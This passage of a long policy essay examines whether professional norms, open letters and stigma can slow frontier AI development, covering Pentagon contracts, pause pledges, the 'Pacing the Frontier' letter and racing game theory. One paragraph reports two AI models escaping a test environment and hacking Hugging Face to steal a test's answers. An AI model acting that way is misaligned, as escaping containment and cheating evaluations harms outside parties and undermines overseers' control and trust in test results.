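| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held until rules replaced it |
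| Embryo editing | Yes | Only afterwards | Less so over time | So far | Yes, in many countries | Mostly held, now under pressure |
| Layoffs in Japan | No | At first | No | No | For dismissals only | Weakened within a decade |
| Synthesisers | Yes | On stage, less on records | No | No | Briefly | Failed |
| AI use at work | No | Rarely | No | No | In places | Use keeps growing |
| Frontier AI development | Disputed | Partly | Yes | No | None that forbids it | Development continues |

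Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. A profession may adopt a formal rule because the norm is already strong, in which case the rule is partly a sign of the norm's success. Rules are also easier to pass when few people would lose money.

AI use at work meets almost none of the conditions. There is no agreed line between spell-checking and AI writing, colleagues can rarely tell who has used AI, and a worker who refuses it may lose pay or a promotion. Narrower refusals do better. ICML's ban on AI in some peer reviews set a clear rule and included a way to catch some breaches, and the screenwriters' union put its protections into a contract. A profession therefore has a better chance of keeping AI out of one task than out of the whole job.

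Work on frontier AI partly resembles biology in 1974, since only a small number of companies can do it. Outsiders can see new models and large data centres, though not what a company trains and keeps to itself. But the companies stand to lose enormous sums by stopping, people disagree about which systems are too dangerous to build, and no single funder like the NIH could enforce an agreement by withholding money. AI researchers who want a norm of restraint would have to make up for those differences.

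### Whether restrained technologies are a precedent for AI

Katja Grace draws a more hopeful lesson from history in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that the world often holds back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. She was responding to a common assumption among people worried about AI that technology follows an inevitable path and that trying to slow it is futile or extreme. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning, the editing of human embryos, geoengineering, recreational drugs and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

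Grace adds that technologies can advance slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while hundreds of thousands of Americans died of bacterial infections each year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think and that people make real choices about technology.

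She also argues that people can coordinate without a world government. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them beautiful, because it is not socially accepted. Norms about offensive speech can persist even if few people agree with the reasons for them, because those who fail to condemn a breach risk being condemned themselves. Restraint also does not have to be complete. She suggests that people worried about AI tend to treat any economic incentive as irresistible, when a modest obstacle may produce a modest but useful delay.

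One objection is that Grace chose cases in which restraint worked. Those cases refute the claim that restraint never happens, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. Estimating that would require a list of all the technologies people tried to hold back, including those where they failed. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, and it is now routine. Recombinant DNA is on Grace's list, but the pause in research lasted only months and the technique became central to biology.

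A more serious objection for anyone hoping to rely on peer norms is that the restraint in Grace's examples came mostly from law. Governments license nuclear power stations and prohibit recreational drugs, regulators stopped the vaccine trials, and treaties restrict biological and chemical weapons. This does not contradict Grace, who claimed that restraint is common, not that informal pressure produces it, but it means her list offers only weak support for stigma as a method. She thinks stigma has clearly slowed scientific research into intelligence, but says the economic value of that research is less clear. This fits the six professional cases, where disapproval worked best when little money was at stake.

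Disapproval can influence the law, though. Grace expects that if people broadly condemned AI progress, this would affect job choices, company policies and eventually national laws. Something like this happened with embryo editing, where scientists objected for decades and prosecutors acted when one of them went ahead. Psychologists' anger produced a referendum and then an enforceable ethics rule. But biologists' restraint helped persuade legislators that they did not need a law.

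Embryo editing is probably Grace's best example. In 2022 she could say that countries were barely pursuing it, although they had no explicit agreement to avoid it and it might make them more competitive. The start-ups of 2025 and 2026 weaken that example, but they don't refute her point about delay, because anyone who wanted to follow He Jiankui has already waited since 2018, and scientists have used those years to improve the editing tools.

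## Safety norms among AI researchers

AI researchers have tried to set standards of conduct for their own field, as biologists did in 1974. They have objected to some military uses of AI, to companies that release models without publishing safety tests, and to companies that keep building more powerful systems while their safeguards lag behind. Universities and companies have given in mostly when they had little to lose.

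| What researchers wanted | Whom they pressed | What complying would cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons without human control | KAIST, a Korean university, 2018 | Almost nothing | KAIST promised within days |
| An end to analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | Google, 2018 | A contract worth a few million dollars | Google left and pledged to avoid weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
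| No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Pentagon contracts, and perhaps a blacklisting | Both signed, with limits that critics consider weak |
| A published safety report | xAI, 2025 | Some staff time | xAI published one six weeks after release |
| A pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic, from 2023 | Its place in the race | Anthropic withdrew its promise in 2026 |
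| Tools for slowing the whole industry | The American government, 2026 | Nothing yet for companies | Wide support and some first steps |

### Two early successes

In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for research on AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, made that promise within days. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who had organised the boycott, then called it off.

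The boycotters had some power over KAIST because a research university needs foreign partners. But they asked for little, since Shin said KAIST had no intention of building such weapons and the centre could continue its other military research. The boycott may have prevented a weapons project or only led KAIST to state its existing plans publicly.

Google's employees won a bigger concession that year. Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it. Several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

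The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft. Either way, other companies largely replaced Google. Maven has grown from a Google contract worth a few million dollars into a $13 billion programme. The protest changed what Google's engineers worked on, but probably did little to slow military AI.

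Google's restraint faded as military work became more valuable. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed its nearly seven-year-old pledge on weapons and surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

By then Google's employees had also lost some of their power to object. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting. She adds that after the protest Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Employees who cannot easily talk to one another also find it harder to learn how many colleagues share their objections.

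### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Existing law does not clearly prohibit such surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

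On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers believed the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their statement that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 200 people had signed by the next day and nearly 900 by 10 March.

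At first the companies' leaders seemed to agree. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on 27 February that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company shared Anthropic's red lines. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had also voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Then Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal.

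OpenAI disputed that it had given in. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company lists a ban on mass domestic surveillance among its red lines and says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Many people were unconvinced. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned.

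The pressure changed the contract. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Altman saying the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording addresses the loophole the legal experts described, but it covers only intentional surveillance. Customers, reporters and employees complained at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to peers.

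Google's employees had less success. In late April, more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged the company to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on networks cut off from the internet. The next day, Google confirmed that it had signed a classified deal for "any lawful government purpose".

Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against surveillance that Google's lacked, but cautioned that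 OpenAI had published less of its contract.

The order of events may explain some of the difference. OpenAI signed just after Anthropic had refused, and drew most of the anger. By the time Google signed, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was doing what others did. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people would see such deals as "the new normal". Similarly, Japanese companies in the 1990s drew less criticism for cutting staff once enough of them had done it.

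Some of the old norm survived inside Google. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been advancing. It publicly blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's managers seem to object to building a particular weapon but not to selling a general model that the military might use in one. This limit is much narrower than what the employees wanted, but it is easier to apply because a reviewer can recognise a drone-swarm project more readily than a harmful query on a classified network.

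The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by cancelling its contracts and labelling it a "supply chain risk", a label previously given only to foreign companies. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief in support of their rival. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different rule. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems.

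Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case of an AI company accepting a large loss to keep to a norm. It does not show that peer pressure can produce such a decision, because Anthropic's leaders held the position before their rivals' employees backed it. Other companies could also see what Anthropic lost by refusing. For Google and OpenAI, the support of 900 of their employees did not outweigh the prospect of losing contracts or receiving a similar label.

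### Publishing safety tests

Leading AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with each major new model, describing how they tested it for dangers. On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one. The company was already being criticized because its chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts the day before.

Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI's release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major laboratories. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company had not yet published the results.

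xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and published cards for its next models too. The criticism may have caused this, but the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice that goes with them. The company would have had to document its tests for European regulators anyway.

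The norm was also looser than the critics implied. In April 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available. Publishing takes little effort for a company that has already run the tests, and it does not oblige the company to hold back a model that did badly on them. California has since made much of the norm law by requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

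### Promises to pause

A company gives up far more by pausing AI training than by publishing a report. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including well-known AI researchers, but no leading company paused.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks, so the idea of defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance spread to other companies.

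In February 2026, the month of its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that pausing alone while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe. Anthropic thus gave up one costly promise, about its own pace, while keeping another, about military use. Perhaps the second seemed more worthwhile because refusing the Pentagon kept Claude out of surveillance and weapons whatever Anthropic's rivals did, whereas a pause would not have stopped their training.

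In July, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI did not confirm that it had, but it shut down the unreleased model involved. Altman said the incident forced a pause in model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It is hard for peers to hold a company to such a pledge when the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

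### Why one company is reluctant to slow down alone

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and show how well one company does, counting both its profits and the risk of a disaster.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 2 |
| Company races | 10 | 4 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and racing gives a payoff 2 higher whatever the rival does. Both race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios uses for the AI industry's position. Knowing the rival's intentions does not help, because racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to slow down. Stigma could help if losing customers, staff or reputation reduced the payoff from racing by more than 2.

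The problem is different if leaders fear a disaster so much that racing against a slower rival is worth only 7. Each company then does best by matching the other, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability x, slowing is worth 2 + 6x and racing is worth 4 + 3x, so it slows down only if x is above two-thirds. Stigma is unnecessary if the company has good evidence that its rival will slow down.

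A joint slowdown is harder with more rivals. Suppose the company has five, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, and the company benefits from slowing down only if all five do. The chance that all five slow down is 59%, so the company races despite its high trust in each rival.

"We Will Not Be Divided," a statement by employees, treated the Pentagon dispute as an assurance problem, in which companies would hold firm once they knew that others would. The outcome looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because Altman declared the same red lines as Anthropic and then made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI would answer that it kept to those lines. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a rival will do.

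### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

They explain that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control. They ask the American government to support international work on the technical means and the rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not promise to do anything themselves.

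The signers of the open letter included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's count of signers as a share of each company's employees on LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 people had signed (9.8%), compared with 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%).

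These shares understate support among researchers, since the totals include sales staff, lawyers and other non-researchers. Senior people also signed at higher rates than average. Still, about 96% of the employees in the count had not signed, and we don't know how many of them disagreed, feared the consequences or never read it. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed, and a slowdown would need every frontier company to join.

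Signing "Pacing the Frontier" carried little risk for employees whose boss had also signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By contrast, a third of the Google employees who opposed classified work asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. "Pacing the Frontier" is therefore good evidence that worry about the speed of AI has become respectable in these companies, but weak evidence that employees would defy their managers over it.

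The signers had reasons to ask for tools instead of pledging restraint. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that companies want a neutral, government-backed body that can check whether a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules. Such a body would raise x in the assurance game.

Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree with each other to delay their products may break antitrust rules, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed, pointed out. Only a government can remove that risk. Governments would also have to deal with China, because American companies fear that slowing down would let Chinese developers take the lead.

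People could also sign the letter without agreeing on whether or when to slow down. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, signed it and said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who also signed, said that to survive, the industry must coordinate to slow down.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, thought the letter gave up too much clarity to attract such a broad group of signers. He argued that phrases such as "may need" and "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems when many signers fear the destruction of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks this was deliberate and worthwhile because it attracted so many important signers.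 They disagree about what the letter was for. Vague wording is enough to show that concern is widespread, but companies need something more specific to know what their peers would condemn.

That same week, on 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It eventually had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. The two letters do not directly contradict each other, but limits on a few companies would be harder to enforce if others could build on powerful models that were already public. OpenAI also endorsed the other letter, and so avoided choosing between the two concerns.

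### What has followed

Josh Gottheimer, an American congressman, endorsed the letter a week later in a *STATEMENT* that also called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026). In September, the AI executive Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

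Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step, the least demanding of the three, on its own, but not the other two.

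Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower AI race, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the call. A leading company might well gain from limits that kept others from catching up. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, even if they are a good idea.

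Anthropic's critics made a broader attack on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also said the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center cited the dropped commitments to pause.

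The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Lawrence Lessig, who also opposes shaming people who write with AI. Guillaume Verdon also signed, though he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and presumably does not think Anthropic should slow down. The signers could agree that Anthropic was hypocritical or too powerful without sharing a norm about how quickly anyone should build AI.

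The share sale went ahead the next day and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The sale provides little evidence about how strong the norm is, because investors are not the company's peers and had hardly any time to react. A better test would be whether researchers leave Anthropic or turn down its job offers, as people who want AI researchers to shun frontier jobs altogether hope they will.

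The statement could also discourage other companies from making safety promises. Its signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Nobody can accuse a rival of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one. If peers punish companies more for breaking promises than for making none, cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise nothing. Authors who disclose AI use face a similar problem when those who hide it escape blame. Still, a promise would mean little if nobody objected when a company broke it.

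On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve the company's alignment work. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would have used up half of it.

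The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he wants the law to require such a limit.

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can slow down somewhat without an agreement. But its own executives made the decision and gave no sign that outside criticism had prompted it, and the delay is modest. The American government had already made companies hold back models for similar periods. In the summer it suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

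*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. But Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and published an accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

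Amodei also describes how he thinks norms spread between companies without a law. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" relies on competition for scarce researchers, whose refusals can hurt a company in a way that petitions usually can't. The evidence for this is his own account, and he has an interest in believing it.

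Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but thinks rivals may overestimate how much a safety practice matters to recruits, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise practices they care little about. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for others to copy it, and its progress pushes them to go faster. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, since the strategy works best for the leading company but being ahead also accelerates the field.

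## The proposal to stigmatise work on frontier AI

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wants to make working on frontier AI shameful, whereas the researchers who signed letters and petitions were mostly asking their companies to behave better. He thinks that if people lost their friends and reputations for building the most capable AI systems, too few skilled people would do it to keep up the current pace.

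### Miller's argument

Miller first made the argument in an essay in May 2023, as a forecast. He was estimating whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by 2043. He thought other forecasters paid too much attention to the technical difficulty and simply assumed that money and talent would keep coming. His reasoning went as follows:

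1. AI will cause harms that outrage ordinary people. He expected educated professionals to lose their jobs, companies to sell disturbing sexual products, and criminals to kill people with hacked cars and drones.
2. Films and novels have taught people to fear AI for generations, so they will blame the whole technology and condemn those who build it.
3. Condemnation destroys the prestige of AI research. Its practitioners aren't used to being disliked, and they can easily move to well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity.
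4. The stigma spreads to anyone who deals with them. Investors treat AI like tobacco or weapons, and banks, law firms and suppliers of computing power stop serving AI companies.
5. Governments find it easier to pass laws and treaties against something that people already condemn, as they did with human cloning and chemical weapons.

Miller expected the informal steps to slow AI more than regulation would. A student can turn down a job, and a pension fund can sell its shares, without waiting for a legislature. He also thought that people who considered the work evil would report anyone who carried on in secret, which would make a ban easier to enforce.

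In 2023 Miller took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for one. He argued in an online debate that people who say AI threatens everyone's children, but will not call its builders evil, do not sound as if they mean it. He wanted people to shun everyone at the leading companies, including those who work on safety, until they quit and spoke out about what they had seen.

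So far the stigma has not affected the people working on frontier AI or its funding. Anthropic's record share sale went ahead the day after its critics published their statement calling the company unsafe. Miller gave the backlash until 2043, so this doesn't refute his forecast. But he named investors as one of the weak points, and they show no sign of being ashamed to invest.

### Researchers who ask their colleagues to leave

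Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, has a good deal of standing to lower an AI researcher's reputation, while a psychologist outside the field has little. In October 2026, Bengio (2026) wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, asking the ones who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He said that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved, and he did not call the researchers evil.

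A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, although he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the dangers continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

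Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about how seriously the staff take the danger, yet he still works there. Persuading researchers that the technology may be deadly is therefore not enough to make them refuse the work, because many already believe it and have other reasons to stay.

### How much a refusal would slow the work

The most common reason to doubt that stigma would work is that someone else would take the job. Oklahoma needed only one willing doctor for its executions, and other companies, including Palantir, took over Project Maven when Google left. Frontier AI companies need thousands of people with rare skills, so they may find it harder to replace those who refuse, but they can also pay more.

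Let f be the share of researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI, and r the share of those whom the companies manage to replace. If 10 out of 100 researchers refuse and the companies replace five, 95 remain. Progress would probably fall by less than 5%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers. An exponent a describes this. If a is 1, progress falls in proportion to the number of researchers, and if it is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The slowdown is then

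slowdown = 1 − (1 − f(1 − r))^a

With a at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Share who refuse (f) | Share of them replaced (r) | Slowdown | Extra time to do a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 4 days |
| 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 9 days |
| 10% | None | 5% | 20 days |
| 50% | 20% | 23% | 106 days |

These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured r or a for frontier AI. The last row is particularly sensitive to a, since the slowdown would be 40% if a were 1 and about 10% if a were 0.2. The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, although losing a few of the best could hurt a company much more than losing many others.

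The first row uses 4% because that share of employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in the count Mowshowitz reproduces. Presumably fewer employees would give up a salary than would sign.

Some supporters of a norm against frontier work have been more hopeful. One guessed in 2023 that if a fifth of researchers at the major companies refused to do it, advanced AI might be delayed by five years. With a at 0.5 and no replacements, that would slow progress by 11%, so a system otherwise five years away would arrive about seven months late. Delaying it by five years would require three-quarters of researchers to refuse, again with no replacements.

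### Who leaves and who stays

The people who refuse are unlikely to be a random sample. A reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online plea to quit, argues that a replacement would be almost as good at the research but would care far less about the risk. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers worry a great deal about catastrophe. Half of them resign, and the company fills 50 of the 100 posts with people who aren't worried. Progress slows by 2.5%, but the worried share falls from 20% to under 11%. If the company later considered hiding a dangerous test result, half as many people inside would be likely to object.

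The same can happen between companies. A campaign may weaken the more careful companies, because shame affects them most, and help a rival that doesn't care.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest defence of working inside a frontier AI company when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for Anthropic in late 2025. His defence is unusual because he accepts most of the case against the companies. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that nobody has an adequate plan for controlling systems much smarter than people, and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk. He would support a global agreement to stop development until people understand the problem much better.

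But no such agreement exists, and Carlsmith thinks people should use the meantime to learn how to make the systems safe. Any slowdown would give them more time for that work. He also thinks a frontier company can do some things that outsiders can't, such as showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and using its influence to support regulation. His own job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm on balance, though he wasn't certain, and he didn't regard the question as decisive because a person can do good in an organisation that does harm.

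Carlsmith concedes several drawbacks to working at Anthropic. A salary, shares and daily contact with colleagues who have made the same choice may bend a person's judgment. He also thinks Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the small supply of safety researchers, and that people might take his presence as an endorsement. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. If he still couldn't do the public writing he wanted, he says, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

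Opponents reply that employees greatly overestimate their influence on a company and underestimate its influence on them. They also doubt that safety research can be kept separate from the race. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Junior staff may never see the worst evidence, and a person can usually sound the alarm from inside only once. Coxon did so after four months and reached more people than most researchers do in a career.

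This dispute resumed in late 2026 over a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, opposed making it the main focus of campaigning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still favours a global pause, so the practical differences are smaller than they look. Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works.

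Alexander wants to preserve a fallback in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their systems only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the cruder plan of racing because "we are the good guys". His objection is strong against any company that judges its own goodness, but weaker against an individual like Carlsmith, who may do safety work at a company without thinking that the company should be racing.

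### A tax or a ban

Other disreputable industries give some idea of how stigma affects a labour market. In 2020 the economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys, Swiss labour-market records and laboratory experiments, and found that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more. In the experiments, which varied the morality of a task but not the effort it required, the people who minded least about acting immorally tended to take the immoral work.

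Stigma therefore makes employers pay more, but the work still gets done, by people with fewer scruples. That supports the worry that careful researchers would leave first, although the result comes from laboratory tasks, which are very different from a career in AI.

Frontier companies could afford to pay employees extra to make up for the stigma. If disapproval led each of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees to demand another $100,000 a year, the company would pay about $560 million more a year, less than 1% of what it raised in its share sale. Someone whose family stopped speaking to them might demand far more, and some people would refuse at any salary, but the company only has to pay enough to attract those who mind less.

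Campaigns for investors to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies have met a similar limit, because when one fund sells, another can buy. The finance researchers Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that selling on ethical grounds has too little effect on companies' cost of capital to change what they invest in, because ethical investors hold too small a share of total wealth. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, who studied the fossil-fuel campaign at Oxford University in 2013, also expected the direct effects to be small. They thought stigma would matter more, partly by leading to legislation. Laws restricting the targeted companies had followed nearly all earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa.

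Withholding money can have more effect when few others can supply it. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks stopped lending to the coal industry, the affected companies borrowed less and were more likely to close power stations. Coal companies could not easily find another lender. AI companies depend on a handful of chip makers and cloud providers, so Miller's fourth step could be powerful if it ever happened. But those suppliers earn a great deal from AI, and some own shares in their AI customers, so they would probably be among the last to give in.

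Miller's critics also pointed to pornography, which has always been disreputable and still makes a great deal of money. One of them concluded that to hinder AI, the stigma would have to be as strong and as widespread as the one against incest. Miller replied that a few people with a camera can make pornography, whereas a frontier model takes large amounts of money, many experts and years of access to computers, so disapproval can hinder it at more points. The difference is real and suggests that stigma could hinder AI more than pornography without being universal, but the money at stake also gives more people a reason to ignore the stigma.

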